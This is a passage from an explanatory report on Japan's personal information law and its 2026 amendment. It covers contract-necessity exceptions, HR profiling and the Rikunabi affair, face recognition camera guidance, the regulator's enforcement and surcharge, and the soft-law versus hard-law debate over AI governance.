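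Some respondents objected to the word "indispensable", arguing that the GDPR requires only that the use be necessary for the contract. Itakura and Terada answer this objection in *諸外国のデータ保護法制における「契約の履行のために必要不可欠な場合」の検討* (2025), a conference paper on how other countries handle the question. In a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "necessary" in Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR to mean that the processing must be essential to performing the contract properly, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. Itakura and Terada think the PPC chose its wording with this judgment in mind.

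In the February 2026 lecture, Itakura also used Article 6(1)(b) to interpret the planned exception, and suggested that examples from the European guidelines would help. The table combines examples from the lecture and the paper.

| Use of the data | Does the contract require it? |
|---|---|
| A shop uses a home address and card details to deliver goods and take payment | Yes |
| A shop uses a home address although the customer chose another delivery point | No |
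| A shop deals with a complaint that the goods were the wrong colour | Yes |
| A company sends invoices for a subscription | Yes |
| A service checks a postcode to see whether it covers the area | Yes, as a step before the contract |
| A shop builds a profile of a customer to target advertising | No |
| A bank checks a customer's identity | No; the bank relies on its legal duty instead |

These examples do not apply directly to Japanese law, because the GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data and the APPI does not. A Japanese shop needs no exception to deliver goods to an address it collected for that purpose, but it may need one to pass the address to a separate company that sells the goods. Itakura mentioned payment and booking platforms because they cannot provide their service without passing data on.

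He stressed that a company cannot make a use of data necessary by writing it into the contract. Otherwise, the paper points out, companies would put the widest possible data clauses into their standard terms. The British regulator likewise holds that targeted advertising is not necessary for a purchase, even if the seller's business model depends on it. Itakura and Terada also wanted the exception to cover steps before a contract, such as an insurer using a driver's claims history to prepare a quote. Without this, the insurer's use of the data would become unlawful whenever the driver turned down the quote.

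The paper does not clearly cover two common activities, fraud prevention and service improvement. Fraud prevention often goes beyond what is needed to perform a contract, and no general Japanese law requires it. Almost every online service lists service improvement among its purposes, but that is not performance of the contract either. Under the GDPR, a company could try to rely on legitimate interests for both. The PPC did not propose such a ground, so a Japanese company that needs to share data to improve its service would still have to ask for consent. Itakura and Terada question whether that is appropriate.

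### How much of the theory is still needed

Remittances are the clearest case in which Itakura may no longer need his theory of unwritten exceptions. In the lecture, he used remittances to illustrate the new exception, and the record of the talk does not mention the theory. The only exceptions to the consent rule for transfers abroad are those listed in Article 27(1). In February, he could not yet tell whether the new exception would be added to that list, but he expected it would be, because officials were using remittances as an example.

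The new exception should also benefit doctors. A patient who comes for treatment presumably wants the clinic to learn about an allergy, and one opinion in the PPC's summary welcomed the proposal as a general version of the implied consent that hospitals already use. The exception would not cover a patient who objects to the exchange. Itakura's theory might cover that case, but the slides do not cover whether a doctor's legitimate business can override a refusal, and under the 2017 guidance, hospitals should respect a request for explicit consent.

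The exception does not help the lawyers whose cases started the argument, because the people who filed disciplinary complaints did not want their names and addresses in court. Another part of the reform, set out in the January policy, may help the lawyers by relaxing the exception for protecting life, body or property. Itakura explained that a business could then rely on that exception if it had a good reason for not seeking consent, even if it could have asked. He thought this might help companies that respond to security threats. On the same reasoning, a lawyer would no longer have to show that asking an opponent for consent was difficult.

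Couriers may need the theory most, but the amendment could make it harder for them to use. If the PPC still regards them as contractors, the new ban on handling data beyond the job will apply to them. The job presumably includes planning today's deliveries, but probably not keeping the addresses to redesign next year's routes. To keep them for that purpose, a courier would have to argue for an unwritten exception to a newly enacted rule.

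The same difficulty affects the whole theory. When Itakura presented it, he could say that legislation had not caught up with practice. Once legislators have reviewed the exceptions and added new ones, a regulator can more easily reply that they left out the remaining cases on purpose. His argument remains stronger for situations that nobody considered during the review, and for duties without exceptions, such as those in Article 32.

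It may also matter in the meantime, because most of the amendment does not have to take effect until July 2028. The limits of the new exception will probably stay unclear for a while after that. Uga expects the relaxed rules about purpose to help businesses once PPC rules or similar documents specify which cases qualify.

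## Guidelines or binding law: profiling, face recognition and AI governance

Companies adopted profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict someone's traits or behaviour, before lawyers had worked out which rules applied to it.

### Profiling employees and job applicants

Itakura, Fujimura and colleagues (2017) warned in *HRテクノロジーにおける個人情報及びプライバシーに関する問題についての考察* that legal analysis of "HR technology", the use of AI in managing staff, had not kept up with the great many systems companies had developed and marketed. They considered profiling and the handling of sensitive information especially acute problems.

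The two problems arise together when software infers a sensitive fact from ordinary ones. Under the PPC's general guidelines, information that merely suggests such a fact, such as the purchase of religious books, is not itself sensitive. An employer who learns that an applicant buys such books therefore does not need consent under the rule on sensitive information.

Three months later, the same four authors turned to the rule on purpose of use in *HRテクノロジーにおける情報の取得及び利用目的に関する考察* (Fujimura, Kameishi and colleagues, 2017), which discussed the legal problems that arise when a company feeds its employees' information into an AI system. For example, a company that collected attendance records to calculate pay may later want to use them to predict who will resign.

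In August 2019 the Japanese press reported that Recruit Career, which ran the student job site Rikunabi, had used AI to profile students on a large scale. The company predicted how likely each student was to turn down a job offer and sold the predictions to 38 large companies. According to Takechi (2023) in *リクナビ事件のその後*, the students had not consented, and employers received the predictions while still choosing whom to hire.

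The PPC had already questioned Recruit Career in July and told it, among other things, that students would find its terms of use hard to understand. The company stopped the service at the end of that month, according to Takeda's *リクナビ事案の概要と教育分野への示唆* (2019). The PPC did not issue its formal recommendation until 26 August, and the labour ministry gave the company administrative guidance in September.

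Takechi describes the 2020 amendment of the APPI and a 2022 amendment of the Employment Security Act as lessons from the affair. The APPI amendment introduced what is now Article 19, which forbids businesses from using personal information in a way that may encourage or induce illegal or unjust acts. It also introduced what is now Article 31, which covers data that the sender cannot link to a person but the recipient will. Under Article 31, if a job site gives an employer a score attached only to a number and expects the employer to match that number to an applicant, the site must first confirm that the applicant has consented.

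Neither article regulates profiling directly. Oki notes in *HRテックにおけるAI活用の法的問題* that Japan has no rules specifically for HR technology, and the 2026 reforms Itakura covered in his lecture do not include a rule on profiling. Employers can use AI services that interview applicants or score them using the company's past hiring decisions. *労働者の採用選考に伴う個人情報の取扱い* (2026), an article in a Japanese labour-studies journal, reports that such services seem to save work and make assessments depend less on the individual recruiter. But a score learned from past decisions can repeat any prejudice in them.

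The 2026 amendment covers more of the data that companies use for profiling. It creates a category for information that does not identify a person but allows someone to contact or target them, such as an email address or a cookie ID (the code a website uses to recognise a browser). Businesses may not acquire or use such information improperly. In the lecture, Itakura gave the example of a company that collects email addresses under false pretences and sells them with health information attached. He found it less clear how the rules apply to cookies, because when a website makes a visitor's browser send data to another company, the Telecommunications Business Act applies, but the website itself has not acquired anything. Uga would also have required businesses to keep all information in the new category secure.

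### Face recognition: from a guidebook to a statute

The first Japanese guidance on commercial cameras dates from January 2017. The current edition, *カメラ画像利活用ガイドブック ver3.0* (2022), comes from an industry consortium, the communications ministry and the economy ministry. Itakura belonged to the working group that prepared it, along with the attorney Ryoji Mori and representatives of companies such as the convenience-store chain Lawson.

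The guidebook is voluntary. It covers uses such as studying how customers move around a shop, but not cameras used against crime or systems that recognise particular customers to offer them personal service. It encourages businesses to do more than obey the law, because even a lawful system can cause a public outcry. It advises them to have a legitimate purpose, to film no more than they need, and to be especially careful in public places that people cannot easily avoid.

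The APPI applies differently depending on what data the system keeps. In the table, "face data" means the numbers software produces from features such as the position of the eyes, nose and mouth.

| What the system does | What it keeps | Is this personal information? |
|---|---|---|
| Counts passers-by, then deletes the images | A number | No |
| Estimates a customer's age and sex, then deletes the image and face data | "Woman, thirties" | Not on its own |
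| Follows a customer around the shop, then deletes the image and face data | A path across the floor | Normally not |
| Recognises customers who return | Face data linked to visits and purchases | Yes, including everything linked to the face data |

The PPC published *犯罪予防や安全確保のための顔識別機能付きカメラシステムの利用について* (2023), on the use of face recognition cameras to prevent crime and keep people safe, after attacks on trains and in stations had increased demand for them. An operator loads the faces of the people it is looking for into a database. The system converts the face of everyone who passes into face data, compares it with the database, and alerts staff if the similarity exceeds a set threshold. A match is only an estimate, and if the operator lowers the threshold, the system will miss fewer of the people sought but flag more people who are not in the database.

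The operator does not normally need consent to collect face images or face data, but the PPC was concerned that linked cameras could track a person over long periods and wide areas, that the systems may work less well for some skin colours, and that people may change their behaviour if they do not know who is filming them. It used "must" for legal duties and "desirable" for further precautions. A business that skips a desirable precaution does not break the APPI for that reason alone, but the PPC still expects it to be open about its system as a whole.

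The document also bears on Itakura's theory of unwritten exceptions, which depends on a connection between tort law and the APPI. The PPC accepts a limited connection. Camera use that invades someone's privacy under tort law does not automatically breach the APPI, but the PPC thinks the factors courts weigh in such cases should also guide the interpretation of Article 19 and of the duty to acquire information properly. This gives Itakura's theory some support, but only for these two broadly worded provisions. It does not mean that a good reason under tort law would excuse a business from asking for consent under Article 27.

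According to the record of his lecture, Itakura said that the PPC had not itself published the guidance on cameras. This is true of the guidebook, for which the PPC's secretariat was only an observer, but not of the 2023 document, which an expert panel drafted and the PPC reviewed and published. The mistake may come from JIPDEC's summary. He is also recorded as saying that the guidance sets out basic practice but does not count as guidelines under the APPI, which is true of both documents.

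Under the 2026 amendment, a business that handles face data must make public certain facts about its use and may no longer pass the data to third parties under the opt-out procedure. The amendment also relaxes the conditions under which people can demand that a business stop using their face data. Uga supports these rules because a face is unique and almost permanent, yet the old law treated face data like any other identifying code.

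Itakura expected the duty to inform people to be strict in places they cannot avoid, such as stations. A notice on a website would not be enough, and the operator would probably have to put up signs at the site some time before filming starts. The guidebook's model notices for a station already combine an advance announcement with a poster near the ticket gates, so a company that followed them should have less to change.

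Requests to stop are harder to handle. A shop that holds only a face image has no name or address to check the requester's identity against. Itakura noted that the shop may need another photograph, and the requester would then have to give it more information about their face.

Itakura saw a similar difficulty in the new rules for children under 16, another subject that the PPC had previously left to guidelines. Japan has no simple way to confirm that an adult is a child's legal representative. He thought important services might have to ask for the family register, while a box in which a parent confirms consent would be realistic for the rest. He did not know whether the PPC would accept that.

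### Enforcement and the new surcharge

Itakura complains that the PPC mainly chooses cases about security failures and rarely ones about consent or purpose. Uga adds that the law has also made it hard for the PPC to issue orders. After making a recommendation, it can issue one only if the business ignores the recommendation without good reason and serious harm to someone's rights is imminent. In about 20 years it has issued one emergency order, which requires no prior recommendation.

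The amendment allows the PPC to issue an order when there is a risk of serious harm, and an emergency order when the harm is imminent. Itakura explained that the PPC will also be able to order preventive measures and will have a legal basis for asking hosting companies and search engines to act against an offending website. Uga thinks the PPC should have been able to order these companies to act, rather than only ask them.

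The amendment also extends the criminal penalties, but Uga expects little from them because police and prosecutors are busy with ordinary crime. He and others had therefore hoped that a surcharge, an administrative penalty that the PPC itself can impose, would deter companies.

The surcharge takes away what a business gained from a serious violation. Itakura listed the violations it covers: improper use under Article 19, improper acquisition under Article 20, providing data to third parties without the required consent under Article 27(1), and misuse of data obtained under the statistics exception. They fall roughly under the rules that, by his account, the PPC has enforced least. The surcharge does not cover failure to keep data secure, although he said the PPC has enforced the security rule most.

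Another planned change may help the PPC find such cases. Businesses have not had to report deliberately giving data to someone who should not have had it, because the reporting rules did not count this as a leak. Itakura said they would have to report this in future.

Could a grossly negligent leak still lead to a surcharge? An early plan covered serious leaks, but the final one did not. Itakura set out two readings:

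- **Reading A:** The law leaves out breaches of the security duty, so a leak cannot lead to a surcharge.
- **Reading B:** If a company's handling of data is bad enough to count as improper use under Article 19, the surcharge can apply whether or not the company also breached its security duty.

He thought that Article 19 might catch extreme cases. However, Reading B is hard to reconcile with the article's wording, which forbids *using* information in ways that may encourage or induce wrongdoing. A company that leaves its customer database open to thieves may encourage a crime, but it does so by neglecting the data rather than using it. The removal of leaks from the plan also supports Reading A.

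Uga considers this omission a serious weakness. A company that spends almost nothing on security can charge lower prices than its competitors, and if its data leaks, it keeps what it saved. He also finds the surcharge too limited. It applies only if the business failed to take due care and the case is large or particularly harmful, and it takes no more than the illegal gain. The EU and China set the maximum at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. Their regulators often impose much less, Uga says, but companies have to plan for the maximum.

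Lawmakers left out lawsuits by consumer groups, and Itakura rejects the argument that these would have flooded the courts. Under existing consumer law, such groups file roughly five cases a year for injunctions and roughly one a year to establish that a company owes consumers money.

### The AI guidelines and the AI Promotion Act

The Japanese government has relied mainly on soft law for AI in general. In April 2024, the communications and economy ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which set out basic principles for a society that uses AI. The ministries update the guidelines regularly, and version 1.2 appeared on 31 March 2026. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that the ministries are also considering a user's handbook and a chatbot to help companies apply them.

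Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June. The government's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（AI法）の概要* describes a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister, a national plan for AI, and official investigations of cases in which AI harms people's rights. The government can then give the business involved guidance and advice.

The Act contains no penalties. One Asia Lawyers explain in *日本のAI法制* (2026) that only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, in effect addresses companies, and that it requires them to cooperate with government measures. The firm still warns companies against doing nothing, because the AI Guidelines for Business and further guidelines issued under the Act in December 2025 describe the conduct expected of them. The government also promises constant review of the law in its second AI plan, of July 2026.

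The government cited a 2023 KPMG survey in its *AI法案 概要* to support the bill. In Japan, 77% of respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use. These figures show demand for rules, but they are little evidence of demand for a law without penalties. The survey also predates the AI Guidelines for Business, so it does not show whether guidelines would have reassured people.

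Japan used its 2023 G7 presidency to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI systems (Yoshinaga, *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, 2025). The law firm White & Case, in *日本初の「AI 法」が成立* (2026), classes both these principles and the AI Guidelines for Business as soft law, and sees the AI Promotion Act as no major departure from that policy.

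The EU chose a binding regulation of 113 articles, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to a Japanese preface by the copyright research centre CRIC, the Act forbids some uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, and has separate rules on transparency and on general-purpose models. Breaches can lead to heavy fines.

Terada and Itakura wrote about this law when it was still a proposal, in *EUにおける2021年AI利用規則案にみるAIリスクと法規制の枠組み* (2021). They expected it to become the world's first comprehensive legal regulation of AI. They examined how the proposal sorted AI into four levels of risk and what it might mean for Japan. They highlighted its high fines and a proposed official review before an employer could use face recognition in hiring. In the paper's summary, they do not say whether Japan should copy the EU.

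Itakura does not assess the AI Guidelines for Business, the AI Promotion Act or the Hiroshima Process in his 2024 slides or 2026 lecture. He comes closest in the lecture, when he explains why a remark by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi about amending the APPI had made the news. He says the national AI plan also contained the policy of amending it. This shows one way the AI Promotion Act can lead to binding law even though it has no penalties, but Itakura does not say whether he approves of the arrangement.

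### The case for and against soft law

In October 2022, Mayu Terada defended soft law in comments to the AI section of the communications ministry's study group on information and communications law (*三部裕幸先生のご発表へのコメント*). She argued that soft law in Japan has in some respects worked like hard law, because official requests and appeals for self-restraint are extremely effective there. She said Japan should explain this better to other countries, though they may find it hard to understand because their legal culture is different. She also feared that stricter regulation in Japan might go too far. Her comments are not evidence of Itakura's views.

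The Rikunabi affair partly supports her view. Recruit Career stopped its service after the PPC questioned the company, almost a month before any formal recommendation. But the PPC was applying a binding statute, and the company had reason to expect tougher action if it continued, so the case is weaker evidence that companies would obey guidelines without such a statute behind them. The practice also ended only after a scandal, and the government then decided that the law needed changing.

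Yoshinaga argues more broadly that Japan's mixture of soft and hard law works well in the country's legal and cultural setting. On this view, the AI Promotion Act need not contain every rule about AI, because statutes such as the APPI already bind companies that use AI. The argument is weaker where AI causes harm that existing statutes do not address well, as may be the case with profiling in recruitment.

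Shimpo, of Keio University, wants to end what he regards as endless experimentation with voluntary rules. In *AI規正論*, he proposes technical standards that companies would in practice have to meet to sell AI products or services. A statute would provide the legal basis, a new AI commission would oversee the system, and assessors would check whether products meet the standards. He hopes this approach would overcome resistance to outright legal bans while leaving room for companies' own efforts. His plan would give the public more assurance than guidelines do, but it would require Japan to build a new regulator and assessment system.

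In *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応* (2023), the attorney Sambe told a business federation that the EU, the United States and Canada had all produced similar AI bills, and asked whether Japan would go its own way or cooperate. This argument from developments abroad is now somewhat weaker. Uga observed in May 2026 that the Trump administration had moved strongly towards promoting AI development, and that the EU was planning to amend the GDPR to take account of AI developers' need for data.

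Itakura raised a practical objection to one of the new binding rules, though he drew no conclusion from it about soft law. Under the 2026 amendment, a business that provides personal data under the opt-out procedure must check who the recipient is and why they want it. The rule is meant to stop criminals from buying lists of potential victims. But some companies sell map data to anyone, and Itakura doubted whether they should have to check every buyer's identity. He thought some businesses might not survive, and that lawmakers had tended to discuss the opt-out procedure in terms of fighting crime and paid too little attention to its other uses.

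Companies and the public may disagree less about binding rules than this debate suggests. Ogawa (2024), in *AI規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, interviewed Japanese businesses and studied public opinion through group interviews and a survey. Both groups broadly accepted that rules should be stricter where the risk is greater. Someone would still have to decide which uses are risky, an issue Terada raised about the EU's proposal in 2022. She warned that how regulators classify uses could greatly affect Japanese industry, and wondered whether Japan would need a new AI review body or could give the task to the PPC.
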